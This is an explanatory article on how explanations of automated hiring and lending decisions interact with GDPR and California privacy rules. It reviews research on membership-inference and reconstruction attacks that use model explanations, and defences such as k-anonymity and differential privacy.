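An explanation can also expose personal data if it goes to an impostor. A former partner who knows that Anna has applied for the job might pose as her and ask for her score. Under the GDPR, a controller may ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about the requester's identity. California requires businesses to verify identity for every ADMT access request and every request to know, and to withhold the specific information if they cannot.

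If Anna has a password-protected account, the company can verify her through its ordinary login but must make her authenticate herself again before it discloses anything. If she has no account, the company needs a "reasonably high degree of certainty" about her identity. It may reach that by matching at least three pieces of information with its records and obtaining a declaration, signed under penalty of perjury, that she is the person concerned. A former partner could probably supply the three facts, so the declaration does more than the matching to deter that kind of fraud. Even after verifying her, the company must not disclose her social security number, account password or fingerprint data, and can only confirm that it holds them.

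### The people in the training data

The right to know covers only information about the person who asks, and this is the five past employees' main protection against Anna's request. Identity checks do not help them, because Anna is not pretending to be any of them. If the company has removed identifying details from the training records, it has no duty to link them to names again, so a former employee might not be able to find out whether the program was trained on her record.

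The regulations do make the company consider these people in advance. A business that uses personal information to train a program for significant decisions must carry out a risk assessment, which weighs harms to people's privacy, such as unauthorised disclosure, against the benefits. The assessment must also record the planned safeguards. For uses that began before 2026 and continue, it is due by 31 December 2027. The agency or the Attorney General can demand the report, which the company must then deliver within 30 days, but Anna has no right to see it.

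Businesses may volunteer combined information about other consumers. For example, the regulations suggest listing the program's five most common outputs, with the percentage of people who received each. Anna might learn that 30% of applicants also scored 40, which would help her compare herself with other applicants but not show whether men with her test score did better. Such figures are safe only if the group is large enough. If three people had applied and scored 82, 79 and 74, a list of the outputs would tell each of them the other two scores.

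### No duty to refer the dispute

The CJEU requires a company to hand disputed data to an authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Neither the Act nor the regulations contain a similar requirement. In California the company makes that decision. It must give its reasons, but need not show the withheld material to anyone unless the agency, the Attorney General or a court asks for it.

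Anna can complain to the agency, but she must set out the facts of the violation and sign under penalty of perjury, which is awkward if she suspects an explanation is incomplete but has not seen what is missing. The agency may investigate but does not have to. Either way, it must tell her in writing what it has done or plans to do, if anything, and why. If it takes up the case, it can audit the company and obtain a subpoena if the company does not cooperate, and it must protect any consumer data it receives. The agency could therefore compare the explanation with the five employees' records without showing them to her. But the rules describe this as enforcement against the company, and they do not provide for the agency to weigh her interests against the employees' and release part of the data to her.

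Section 1798.155 sets fines of up to $2,500 for each violation and $7,500 for each intentional one, before adjustments for inflation, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*. A company that wrongly withholds one explanation risks a small fine, but the total could be large if it does the same to hundreds of applicants.

### Two different rules against discrimination

Section 1798.125 of the CCPA, which lawyers often call its non-discrimination rule, protects people from being penalised for using their privacy rights. A shop may not charge a customer more because she asked for her data, and the delivery company may not reject Anna's next application because she asked about her last one. The rule does not cover discrimination by sex or race. The company does not break it by refusing a request for a reason the Act allows, so leaving out the five employees' records is not retaliation.

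If Anna believes that the program scored her lower because she is a woman, she needs to rely on civil rights law. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as sex, race, age and disability. The state's Civil Rights Council issued regulations under the Act, in effect since 1 October 2025, that make it unlawful for an employer to use an automated-decision system that discriminates against applicants or employees on a protected ground. The regulations also cover systems that only help a human decide, so they still apply to a hiring program even if a recruiter's review takes it outside the ADMT rules.

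The Civil Rights Council's regulations do not give Anna an explanation either, but they require employers to keep the data from automated decision systems for four years, including data used to develop or customise a system for that employer. This data concerns other applicants and past employees, and comparing it with her own may be the only way to prove bias. Whether an employer tested its system for bias can also count as evidence in a dispute.

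The privacy rules touch on biased decisions in one place. Normally a business must let people opt out of ADMT or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. A company that is hiring doesn't have to offer either option if it uses the program only to assess the applicant's ability to do the job, and the program works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The company must tell Anna in its notice which exception it relies on, but it does not have to show her evidence that the program is unbiased. A program that predicted whether she would soon look for another job would probably not qualify, because the regulations exclude interest in other work from their definition of performance.

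### Anna's rejection in California and in Vienna

Suppose the same company rejects Anna in the same way in California after 1 January 2027 and in Vienna.

| | California | Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must explain | the purpose, the logic and how it used her result | the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data |
| Time limit | 45 days, or 90 with an extension | one month, or three with an extension |
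| Human review of the rejection | not if the hiring exception applies | yes, if the company relies on a contract or her consent |
| Who decides whether she sees the five employees' records | the company, subject to any investigation | the authority or court, if the records are part of the information due to her |
| Can she sue for the explanation? | no | yes |

Under the GDPR, she can sue the company, claim compensation for any damage, and challenge a decision of the supervisory authority in court. In California, consumers "cannot sue businesses for most CCPA violations", according to Attorney General guidance quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie. They can sue only over certain data breaches. The Act also bars them from using a violation of its other sections as the basis for a lawsuit under a different law.

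She can sue for discrimination, though, after filing a complaint with the state's Civil Rights Department and receiving permission to go to court. She could then demand other applicants' records as evidence, and the CCPA would not prevent the company from obeying a court order to produce them. If the program worked badly but did not treat women or any other protected group worse, she would have no such claim and would have to rely on the agency to find out whether the company's explanation was true.

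## How much can an explanation reveal about the people in the training data?

The GDPR and California's rules don't normally require a company to send Anna other people's records, but a counterfactual about her alone can still reveal some of their data. Her loan example is small enough to calculate exactly how much.

### What the €32,000 threshold reveals

Anna's threshold of €32,000 is the midpoint between the incomes of two borrowers, who earn €27,000 and €37,000. Someone who knows the lender's rule, one borrower's income, and that this borrower is one of the two who set the threshold can compute the other's income (2 × €32,000 − €27,000 = €37,000). Someone who knows the rule but neither income learns only that two borrowers' incomes add up to €64,000.

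An explanation would reveal more if the lender also told each applicant how many of the five nearest borrowers had repaid. That number rises from one to two at an income of €29,000, the midpoint between the borrowers earning €24,000 and €34,000. Applicants who compared enough letters could find that point too, and would then know the sum of two more borrowers' incomes.

The threshold can show whether a particular person is in the records. Suppose an acquaintance knows seven of the eight records and wonders whether the lender also has a default by the borrower earning €33,000. Without that record, the threshold would be €30,500. Anna's letter gives it as €32,000, so the record must be there. The threshold doesn't show whether the borrower earning €40,000 is in the records, because it is €32,000 with or without that borrower.

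A real lender has thousands of records with many facts in each, and nobody is likely to know almost all of them. Researchers have therefore tested what people who know less can find out from explanations of larger models. They call the person who tries this an attacker, who could be a curious neighbour or an ex-husband.

### Counterfactuals copied from a real person

Some programs generate counterfactual explanations by finding a past customer who got the result the applicant wanted and presenting that customer's details as the goal. The advice is realistic because a real person has that combination of details. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022) pointed out in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations* that the reader may be able to identify that person, and named this an explanation linkage attack.

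Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved him if he had been a 41-year-old vet in a certain village, earning €58,000 and owing €12,000. If that profile is a real person's record and the village has only one vet of that age, he now knows her income and debts. Her age, job and village identify her only in combination. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) calls such facts quasi-identifiers, the usual term.

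How much a counterfactual copies from the training data depends on the method that generates it. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how many training records each counterfactual matched exactly. One method returns a similar past record that had the other outcome. On HELOC, a dataset about home equity loans with 23 facts per person, its counterfactuals matched 0.8 records on average, so most of them were somebody's complete entry.

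The NICE method starts from the applicant's own data and replaces values one at a time with those of the nearest person who got the other result, until the decision changes. Its counterfactuals had almost no exact matches on HELOC. On COMPAS, a dataset with only eight facts about each American defendant, they had about three each. Three matches can be safer than one, because the reader cannot tell which of the three defendants the explanation describes.

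Babaei and colleagues also tried two methods that adjust the applicant's own values without copying anyone else's, including the one Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. The resulting explanations matched almost no training records on any of the four datasets.

### Working out who was in the training data

Even if an explanation contains nobody's details, it may help an attacker find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In experiments on this attack, called membership inference, the attacker usually has the person's full record already, including facts such as income and debts, and learns only whether the model trained on it. That can still reveal something private. If a hospital trained the model only on its diabetic patients, an attacker who learns that someone's record was used also learns that they have diabetes.

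Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, carried out the first large study of this risk. They concentrated on gradient explanations, a type of feature attribution that states, for each input, how strongly the model's output would react to a small change in it. Their test measured how widely these numbers spread:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\phi_i - \mu)^2$$

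Here *φᵢ* is the number for input *i*, *n* is the number of inputs and *μ* is the average of the numbers. If the result was below a threshold, the test labelled the person a member of the training data. The idea is that training tends to push the boundary between decisions away from the people in the training data, so the model's predictions for them are confident and small changes in their data have little effect. For someone outside the training data who is close to the boundary, a small change can affect the prediction a lot, so some of the numbers are large.

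In each experiment, half the people tested were in the training data, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The test did better than guessing on two datasets. Purchase contains the shopping histories of 197,324 customers, with 600 yes-or-no facts about each, and Texas contains 67,330 hospital stays, with 6,170 facts about each. An attacker could estimate the threshold by training imitation models on similar data. Shokri and colleagues trained three and did nearly as well as with the best possible threshold.

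The test did no better than guessing on Adult, American census data used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, or on Hospital, which holds 127 facts about each diabetic patient. It also failed on images, where the spread varied too much from one picture to the next.

The models' accuracy helps explain the difference. The Texas model classified 98% of the patients it had trained on correctly but only 52% of new ones, which suggests it had largely memorised its training data. The Adult model classified 85% of people correctly in both groups. If a model behaves the same on new people as on those it trained on, its explanations give an attacker little help in telling the two groups apart.

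The number of inputs per person also mattered. On artificial data, Shokri and colleagues found almost no link between the gradient values and membership in the training data with fewer than about 100 inputs, but a clear link with about 1,000 to 10,000. A credit model that uses a few dozen inputs is much closer in this respect to the Adult dataset than to the Texas dataset.

The researchers found no evidence that the explanation helped an attacker who also knew how wrong the model's prediction was for each person. The explanation therefore matters most when a company otherwise discloses little, such as only a yes or no.

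Shokri and colleagues also tested LIME and SmoothGrad, which explain a decision by running the model on many slightly altered versions of the person's data. An attacker with these explanations did no better than guessing. But the LIME experiments were small because the method is slow, and at that size even the gradient test failed on Purchase. Shokri and colleagues suspect that such methods reveal less because they describe how the model behaves on artificial cases, which would also make them less faithful as explanations.

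### Explanations that show training records

In the same study, Shokri and colleagues tested explanations that list the training records with the most influence on a decision, using simple models with 1,800 or 2,000 training records each. A record's influence is how much the applicant's result changes when the record is removed and the model is retrained. Such an explanation would show Anna the borrowers whose records most affected the decision about her.

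If an explanation lists the training records that most influenced a prediction, an attacker can check whether someone is in the data by entering that person's details and looking for their record in the list. This can work because a record often strongly influences its own prediction. When each explanation listed five records, this method exposed 21% of the people in the Adult dataset and 63% of those in the Hospital dataset. The attacker can be certain of a match because the explanation displays the record itself.

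The attacker can also collect the records of people they know nothing about. Random queries do not work well, because the same few unusual records keep coming up. Shokri and colleagues designed queries on which the records already found had no influence, so new ones came up. On a set of 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 numbers, they recovered 1,790, or 99.4%. They recovered only 4.6% of the Adult records and 4.0% of the Hospital records, because the method finds at most about as many records as the model has input features.

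The 99.4% figure comes from a small set of harmless pictures, but the Hospital result is more worrying than it looks because 4.0% of 2,000 records is about 81 patients.

### Why minorities are often more exposed

Shokri and colleagues noticed that the records appearing most easily in explanations were often unusual, such as a picture of a bird eating a fish among the pictures of fish. They then compared groups of people, again by checking whether each person appeared in an explanation of their own prediction.

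| Dataset | Group | Share of the data | Exposed when explanations list one record | Exposed when they list five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | everyone | 100% | 33% | 63% |
| Hospital | children up to 10 | 0.2% | 61% | 100% |
| Hospital | Asian Americans | 0.6% | 33% | 70% |
| Hospital | white patients | 75% | 32% | 62% |
| Adult | everyone | 100% | 10% | 21% |
| Adult | Asian or Pacific Islander people | 3% | 21% | 40% |
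| Adult | Black people | 10% | 9% | 16% |
| Adult | people under 20 | 5% | 0% | 1% |

Young children were the most exposed, but there were only about four of them in each training set. Most ethnic minorities in the Hospital data were only slightly more exposed than white patients. In the Adult data, the risk for Asian and Pacific Islander people was about twice the average, while the risk for Black people and young people was below average.

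The exceptions suggest that the risk depends on how hard a person's result is to predict from similar people. Hardly anyone under 20 in the census data earned more than $50,000, so the model could predict young people's incomes correctly without relying on any one of them. An Asian American patient with few similar patients in the data has a more noticeable effect on the model. Similarly, in Anna's example, removing the borrower who earns €40,000 changes nothing, but removing the one who earns €33,000 moves the threshold.

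Shokri and colleagues called these findings preliminary but troubling. People often ask for explanations because they suspect that a program treats a minority unfairly, and showing them training records could expose members of that minority more than anyone else.

### What attacks on credit data achieve

Later research has tested more kinds of explanation. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Thirteen cover copying the model, which mainly harms the company, nine cover membership inference, and four cover reconstructing someone's data. One study falls into two of these groups.

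The usual measure of success in membership inference is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the attack rates a randomly chosen person from the training data as more likely to be a member than a randomly chosen person from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

An attack's false-positive rate is the share of people outside the training data whom it wrongly identifies as members. Researchers also often set this rate at 1% and measure how many real members the attack finds. Random guessing would find 1% of them. An attack that performs poorly on average can still do well on this measure if it identifies a few people with confidence.

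Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2022), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse*, tested an attack that uses counterfactuals to infer whether someone was in the training data. The attacker has a refused person's record and the one counterfactual the company sent them, and measures the distance between the two. If training pushes the line between refusal and approval away from the people in the data, that distance should be larger for them. In a stronger version, the attacker compares the distance with those from imitation models trained without that person's record.

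The attack did best on HELOC, the home equity data, where it reached an AUC of 0.679. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 5.13% of the members (people in the training data). If it were run on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it would flag about 51 members and 10 non-members, so about five in six flags would be correct. With 99,000 non-members instead of 1,000, it would flag 990 of them, and only about one flag in 20 would be correct.

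In that best case, members were closer to their counterfactuals than other people were. The program that generated the counterfactuals had learned to imitate real data, and Pawelczyk and colleagues think its suggestions were therefore close to training records. An attacker who expected members to be further away, as in the other experiments, would have done worse than guessing.

In June 2026 Babaei and colleagues presented an attack that needs no access to the company's model. The attacker has only a set of counterfactuals that the company sent to various people, plus 500 records of similar people who were not in the training data. The attack combines the results of six tests designed for synthetic data, artificial data that imitates real records. Most of the tests check whether the counterfactuals cluster unusually closely around the targeted person.

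| Data | Facts per person | AUC in Pawelczyk and colleagues | AUC in Babaei and colleagues, from counterfactuals alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 8 | not tested | 0.602 to 0.694 |
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 23 | 0.487 to 0.679 | 0.491 to 0.534 |
| Adult (income) | 14 or 9 | 0.497 to 0.510 | 0.509 to 0.514 |
| ACS (income, newer census data) | 10 | not tested | 0.505 to 0.513 |
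| Diabetes (hospital readmission) | 42 | 0.500 to 0.505 | not tested |

The ranges cover the different ways of producing counterfactuals. On most of the data, both attacks were close to guessing. Babaei and colleagues also ran the distance attack on HELOC, and it scored below 0.5 with all four of their methods. Pawelczyk and colleagues had measured an AUC of about 0.59 with one of those methods, that of Wachter and colleagues. The two teams trained different models, so their results don't contradict each other, but a lender can't assume that the published figure for credit data applies to its own model.

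COMPAS, the exception in the newer study, was its smallest dataset, and Babaei and colleagues note that models memorise more from small datasets. They also conclude that counterfactuals resembling real records are more vulnerable to their attack. This fits their HELOC results, where the method that returns past records had the highest AUC and exposed 4.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%. But on COMPAS, the highest AUC, 0.694, came from the method of Wachter and colleagues, which does not return real people's records.

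An attacker using only counterfactuals needs many of them. Babaei and colleagues found that the attack worked best with 500 to 1,000 counterfactuals on the smaller datasets and 5,000 to 10,000 on the larger ones. One refused applicant does not have that many, but a claims company or campaign group that collects refusal letters from its members might. Limiting how often each person can ask would not stop people from pooling their answers.

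### How much of the leak comes from the explanation

The highest figures in the review come from images. Oksuz and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues used explanations to find the parts of a picture that most affected a model's prediction, then altered those parts and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. Across seven kinds of explanation, this attack reached AUCs of 0.915 to 0.931. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified between 2.2% and 3.7% of the members of the training set.

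These numbers overstate the danger of the explanations. When Liu and colleagues altered parts of the pictures without using any explanation, their attack still did much better than older ones. So some of the success comes from running the model on many altered versions of each picture, which an attacker can do even if the company explains nothing. Oksuz and colleagues argue that a fair test has to compare the same attacker with and without the explanation, and that many studies change several things at once.

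*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison closer to that. The attacker used the model's predictions either alone or with counterfactuals. On a dataset of brainwave recordings, the counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%, according to the review. Each recording has only 14 measurements, so having few inputs does not guarantee safety. But the attacker had a lot of similar data to practise on, and the counterfactuals came from NICE, which copies values from real records.

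Ezzeddine and colleagues add that if outsiders can work out whose records trained a model, the model itself is more likely to count as personal data under the GDPR. A lender could then no longer treat its model as anonymous just because it has deleted the customer files.

### Rebuilding the record behind an explanation

Explanations can also expose the person they were written for. Suppose a lender scores applicants with a simple formula that adds two points for every €1,000 of income, and the average applicant earns €38,000. It tells Anna that her income changed her score by −14 points compared with the average. Anyone who sees this figure and knows the formula can work backwards:

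$$2 \times (x - 38) = -14 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 31$$

Anna earns €31,000. The −14 is a Shapley value, a common type of feature attribution that gives each input a share of the gap between a person's score and the average score. Oksuz and colleagues cite a proof by Toma and Kikuchi that exact Shapley values from a linear model like this one are enough to reconstruct the person's data perfectly.

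For more complex models, the attacker gets an estimate of the data. Luo and colleagues, whose work the review also covers, tested explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Their attacker submitted made-up customer data to learn how the inputs relate to the explanations, then estimated a real customer's data from that customer's explanation. The most important inputs were the easiest to recover, and neural networks were generally the most vulnerable models. The attack did not require the customer to be in the training data.

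Anna already knows her own income, so this does not matter if only she reads the letter. But the lender might also send her explanations of other people's decisions for comparison, similar to the list the expert in the Vienna credit score case wanted. An agency might try to protect the customers on such a list by replacing their ages and addresses with the points each earned. If the formula is simple, those points could be converted back into the ages and addresses.

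Leaving sensitive facts out of a model's inputs may not be enough either. Duddu and Boutet, also in the review, inferred people's race or sex from feature attributions even when the model had never received that information, because other inputs were related to it. The attributions revealed more than the model's predictions did.

### What a lender could safely send

A lender puts other people's data at little risk if its letter to Anna says in words which facts counted most against her, such as her income and two recent missed payments. The attacks on feature attributions use the exact attribution values, which the letter does not contain.

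A counterfactual made by adjusting Anna's own details is also fairly safe if the credit model has a few dozen inputs, was trained on thousands of records, and is about as accurate for new applicants as for past ones. On HELOC, attacks on counterfactuals made with the method of Wachter and colleagues had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.59. A lender can check whether its model meets these conditions before it sends letters. The model Anna's lender uses does not meet them, because its threshold depends on eight people.

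Exact feature attributions need more care because they may reveal the data of the person they describe, though for a model of this kind they reveal little about the training data. The lender can send Anna her own attributions, and should protect them like the rest of her file.

The lender should not send an applicant any records from the training data, or a counterfactual copied from one, even without names. She would then already have somebody's data and would only have to recognise the person. A tool on the lender's website that lets people test thousands of imaginary applicants is also riskier than a letter, because it gives them the many answers that the stronger attacks need.

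These judgements are based mostly on averages. An attack that does no better than chance overall (an AUC of 0.5) can still identify a few unusual people, and Babaei and colleagues warn that a failed attack does not guarantee privacy. The judgements also depend on the data the lender's model uses. A bank that scores customers on thousands of individual card payments has data more like the Texas hospital records than the census, and even an explanation that mentions nobody else could reveal who the bank's past borrowers were.

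## Can an explanation be made safe for other people and still be useful?

Anna's lender can protect its past borrowers by giving her a vaguer answer, hiding a copied record in a group, training its program so that no single record has much effect, or altering the numbers before sending them. Each method makes either the explanation or the decision less precise.

### Round numbers about Anna alone

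The simplest method is to tell Anna only about her own data, in round numbers. Her exact threshold of €32,000 can reveal whether a particular borrower is in the records. Suppose the lender rounds it up to the next multiple of €5,000 and tells her that it would have approved her at €35,000. If any one of the eight borrowers had been missing, the exact threshold would have been between €30,500 and €33,500, which also rounds up to €35,000. She would therefore get the same letter with or without that borrower.

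The lender has to round up, because rounding to the nearest €5,000 would give €30,000, and it would refuse Anna at that income. She may therefore wait for a pay rise of €4,000 when she needs little more than €1,000.

Rounding helps here partly by luck. If the lender rounded up to the next €1,000, the figure would again depend on whose record was missing. Even with €5,000 steps, a record that moved the threshold from €34,900 to €35,100 would change the rounded figure from €35,000 to €40,000. Rounding therefore reduces the risk but does not put an upper limit on it.

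### Hiding a copied record in a group

When a program uses a real customer's record as a counterfactual, the reader may recognise that customer. Goethals and colleagues pointed out this risk and proposed making such explanations k-anonymous, which means that every released record must match at least k−1 others on the traits that could identify someone.

*Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (Goethals, 2024) illustrates the method with ten invented customers. A lender refuses Lisa, who is 21, single, lives in Brussels and earns $50,000. The most similar customer it accepted is Fiona, who is 24, single, lives in Antwerp and earns $60,000. The lender tells Lisa that it would have accepted her if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more. Fiona is the only 24-year-old woman from Antwerp in the data, so Lisa can work out that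 Fiona earns $60,000.

The algorithm, CF-K, looks for a similar customer who also got the loan and finds Gina, who is 27 and lives in Antwerp. It widens the age in the advice from 24 to "24 to 27". Ingrid, who is 26 and also from Antwerp, fits too, so the description now matches three women.

The wider advice may be wrong, though. In the example, the model accepts a single woman in Antwerp on $60,000 if she is 24 or 25 but refuses her at 26 or 27, so half of the advice doesn't work. Goethals calls the share that works the "pureness" of the explanation and measured it on six datasets, with groups of at least ten people.

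| Dataset | People with a unique combination of identifying traits | Detail lost through wider ranges | Advice that still works | Advice that works if the company anonymises the whole dataset instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 3% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 90% |
| CMC (contraception) | 4% | 4% | 93% | 69% |
| German (credit) | 84% | 21% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Heart (disease) | 5% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
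| Hospital (costs) | 6% | 3% | 91% | 64% |
| Informs (income) | 76% | 10% | 85% | 72% |

Detail lost is the average width of the ranges relative to the full range of possible values. This loss was greatest in the German credit data, where nobody shared their identifying traits with nine others, so the algorithm had to widen every explanation. Anonymising only the explanations worked better than anonymising the whole dataset because most records never appear in an explanation.

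k-anonymity also leaves a gap in the protection. CF-K widens only the traits that outsiders might already know, such as age and city, and keeps the income exact. Two of the three women who fit Lisa's advice do earn $60,000, so someone who guesses that figure for Fiona is right. If all three earned $60,000, the group would not protect their incomes at all. A stricter rule, l-diversity, requires several different values of the private fact within each group, but an explanation about income has to be fairly specific about income to be useful. Readers who compare several explanations can also narrow the ranges.

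### Deleting suggestions or learning from groups

*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* reported that k-anonymity greatly reduced the amount of valid advice, even with groups of only two. However, it tested a harsher version than CF-K. It generated 100 suggestions for each person and deleted every suggestion that did not share its identifying traits with at least one other, and it never widened an age into a range. The result is good evidence against deleting unusual suggestions, but it does not contradict the 85% to 100% that Goethals measured with ranges. Deletion also did not stop an attacker from matching many of the remaining suggestions to people in an outside dataset.

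The same paper proposes an alternative called L2C, which sorts numbers into groups before it looks for advice to give. Anna's lender could sort its eight borrowers into four pairs, with incomes of €24,000–27,000, €29,000–30,000, €33,000–34,000 and €37,000–40,000. A small neural network then learns which changes of group would reverse a refusal. It might suggest the third group to Anna and give her its midpoint, €33,500, as a target. No borrower earns that amount, and the lender would approve Anna if she did.

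L2C's suggestions all worked on four datasets. On the German credit data, an attacker who knew the groups could match 0.2% of L2C's suggestions to a record in another copy of the data, compared with 24% and 27% for two other programs. But 62% of the combinations of identifying traits in L2C's suggestions appeared only once, so the suggestions were not k-anonymous. L2C also has no specific defense against membership inference.

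### The guarantee in differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much one person's record can change what a company releases. The company has to build chance into the release. If *M* is the procedure that produces it, the rule is:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

*D* and *D′* are any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and *S* is any set of possible results. The inequality must also hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. A small ε (epsilon) means every result is almost as likely with the person's record as without it. δ (delta), often one in 100,000, is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

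Anna's exact threshold cannot meet this rule for any useful ε and δ. Removing the borrower earning €33,000 always changes the threshold, so one letter is enough to tell whether the lender's dataset included that borrower.

Suppose the lender instead wants to publish how many of its eight borrowers repaid, which is four. Adding or removing one person changes that count by at most one. The lender can satisfy the rule with δ = 0 by adding a random number to the count. It draws the number from a bell-like curve called the Laplace distribution, with an average size of 1/ε. For ε = 1, it might publish 3.2 or 5.1.

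The inequality also limits what an attacker can learn. By Bayes' rule, a release can multiply the attacker's odds that someone is in the data by at most *e*^ε when δ is zero. An attacker who starts with even odds and sees a release with ε = 1 can reach odds of at most 2.72 to 1:

$$\frac{e}{1+e} = \frac{2.72}{3.72} \approx 73\%$$

If the attacker starts with a suspicion of 1%, the release can raise it to at most 2.7% when ε = 1. The limit weakens quickly as ε grows. For an attacker who starts at 50%, the limit is 95% when ε = 3 and more than 99.99% when ε = 10.

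The guarantee also limits attacks that try to identify a few people with high confidence. With ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of people outside the training data can correctly flag at most 2.7% of the people in it, plus δ. The strongest attack by Pawelczyk and colleagues on home-loan data found 5.13%, which would not have been possible if the guarantee had covered the counterfactuals.

Differential privacy does not hide general patterns. If people in one district often default, a differentially private model can still learn this, and a reader can apply it to a neighbour who lives there.

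### Which explanations keep the guarantee

To train a model privately, companies usually use a method called DP-SGD. Ordinary training repeatedly calculates how each record would adjust the model's weights and applies the average. DP-SGD caps the size of each record's adjustment and adds random noise before applying the average, so no single record noticeably changes the model.

Oksuz and colleagues set out an argument, which they credit to Patel and colleagues, that an explanation computed only from such a model is as private as the model itself. Anyone with the model could compute the explanation without touching the records again. In symbols, let *g* be any calculation that uses only the model and the applicant's own data, and let *g*⁻¹(*S*) be the set of models for which it gives an answer in *S*. Then:

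$$\Pr[g(M(D)) \in S] = \Pr[M(D) \in g^{-1}(S)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in g^{-1}(S)] + \delta$$

A bank could therefore send thousands of letters explaining decisions from one privately trained model, and applicants who pooled them all still couldn't learn more than the privacy limit allows. The letters would also be true, because the noise went into the model that made the decisions, and the explanations can describe that model exactly.

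An explanation loses this protection if producing it uses the training records again. Searching the records for a similar successful customer is an obvious case. Less obviously, the method of Wachter and colleagues measures how much each input typically varies in a dataset, and Shapley values compare an applicant with an average customer. If those figures come from the training records, the model's guarantee does not cover them. The company can instead take them from public data, or add noise to them and count the extra risk. The simplest way to count it is to add up the epsilons. Training a model with ε = 1 and then sending 100 letters, each produced from the records with ε = 0.1, gives a total of 11.

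Private training also protects only the people in the training data. Anna was never in that data, so the guarantee does not help her if an outsider gets hold of her exact feature attributions and works back to her income. To reduce this risk, Oksuz and colleagues recommend ordinary security for stored explanations, such as restricted access, encryption, logs and limits on how long the company keeps them.

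### What happened when counterfactuals met private training

Ezzeddine and colleagues found that their counterfactuals helped an attacker find brainwave recordings in the training data. They also ran the attack on neural networks trained with DP-SGD, using a δ of one in 100,000. One model predicted from brainwaves whether a person's eyes were open, and another identified a building from Wi-Fi readings. The attack figures below are for the brainwave data.

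| ε | Highest certainty possible from even odds | Model accuracy, brainwaves | Model accuracy, Wi-Fi | Attack accuracy without counterfactuals | Attack accuracy with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no privacy | 100% | 96% | 100% | 58% | 77% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 90% | 86% | 57% | 68% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% | 81% | 38% | 74% |
| 3 | 95% | 87% | 75% | 27% | 79% |
| 1 | 73% | 82% | 40% | 26% | 43% |

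Researchers concluded that releasing counterfactuals can substantially undermine the protection of private training. They generated the counterfactuals with NICE, which takes values from the original records. Their conclusion is a fair warning about their system, but it does not refute the mathematical guarantee, which covered the model but not the counterfactuals.

The attack figures are also hard to interpret. On a yes-or-no question, an attacker who is right 26% of the time could reverse every answer and be right 74% of the time. The low scores without counterfactuals may therefore reflect a badly tuned attack as much as strong privacy, and part of the increase may only mean that the counterfactuals corrected the attack. Ezzeddine and colleagues did not test counterfactuals made from a private model alone, the combination a careful lender would choose.

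The loss of accuracy is clearer. With ε = 1, the brainwave model made 18 errors in every 100 cases instead of four, and the Wi-Fi model became nearly useless. In lending, errors like these would mean wrong refusals and bad loans. The counterfactuals were less affected. On the brainwave data, the changes they suggested stayed about the same size at every level of ε.

The researchers also tried training on fewer records, since an attacker cannot find a record that the company never used. They started with a small sample and repeatedly added the records about which the model was least confident. On the Wi-Fi data, a tenth of the records was enough for full accuracy. A lender could protect most of its customers this way with little loss of accuracy, but the records it kept would tend to belong to customers whose results are hard to predict. Shokri and colleagues found in their experiments that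 such people were also the easiest to expose.

### Altering the explanation instead of the model

Instead of retraining its model, a company can change the explanation before sending it. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 kinds of explanation. For methods with adjustable settings, they searched for settings that leaked less. For the rest, they capped the explanation's largest numbers, set the smallest to zero and added random noise, in that order.

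Suppose a lender's formula gives Anna −14 points for her income, −6 for missed payments and −1 for a recent change of address. Capping each deduction at 10 points and setting any under 2 to 0 leaves −10, −6 and 0. With noise added, she might receive −9.3, −6.8 and 0.4. She can still see that her income mattered most. A stranger who read her letter and used the lender's formula to work back from the income figure would get about €33,000 instead of €31,000.

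Ben Hmida and colleagues measured leakage as the share of people in the training data whom an attacker could identify from explanations alone while wrongly flagging 0.1% of outsiders. Their changes cut this share by between 46.5% and 95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. For Shapley values on pictures of traffic signs, the share fell from 29% to 0.3%. Some methods still leaked a lot. On one set of images, the share for a method that explains pictures with if-then rules fell only from 43% to 20%.

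These figures come only from image classifiers, which take thousands of pixels as input and so give an attacker far more numbers to work with than a credit model with a few dozen inputs. The researchers also measured usefulness narrowly, by how little an explanation changed when they slightly altered the picture. A lender that gave every applicant the same explanation would score perfectly on that measure. The researchers did not test whether anyone understood the explanations or could act on them.

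The protection has no formal guarantee either. Ben Hmida and colleagues chose the settings with the same attack that they used to measure the results, so a new attack might do better. Oksuz and colleagues describe two other defences that failed. One slightly altered the explanations to stop outsiders from copying a model, but reduced the copies' accuracy by less than one percentage point. The other disguised a model's confidence scores but left its explanations alone, and attacks that used the explanations still reached AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89, where 0.5 is random guessing.

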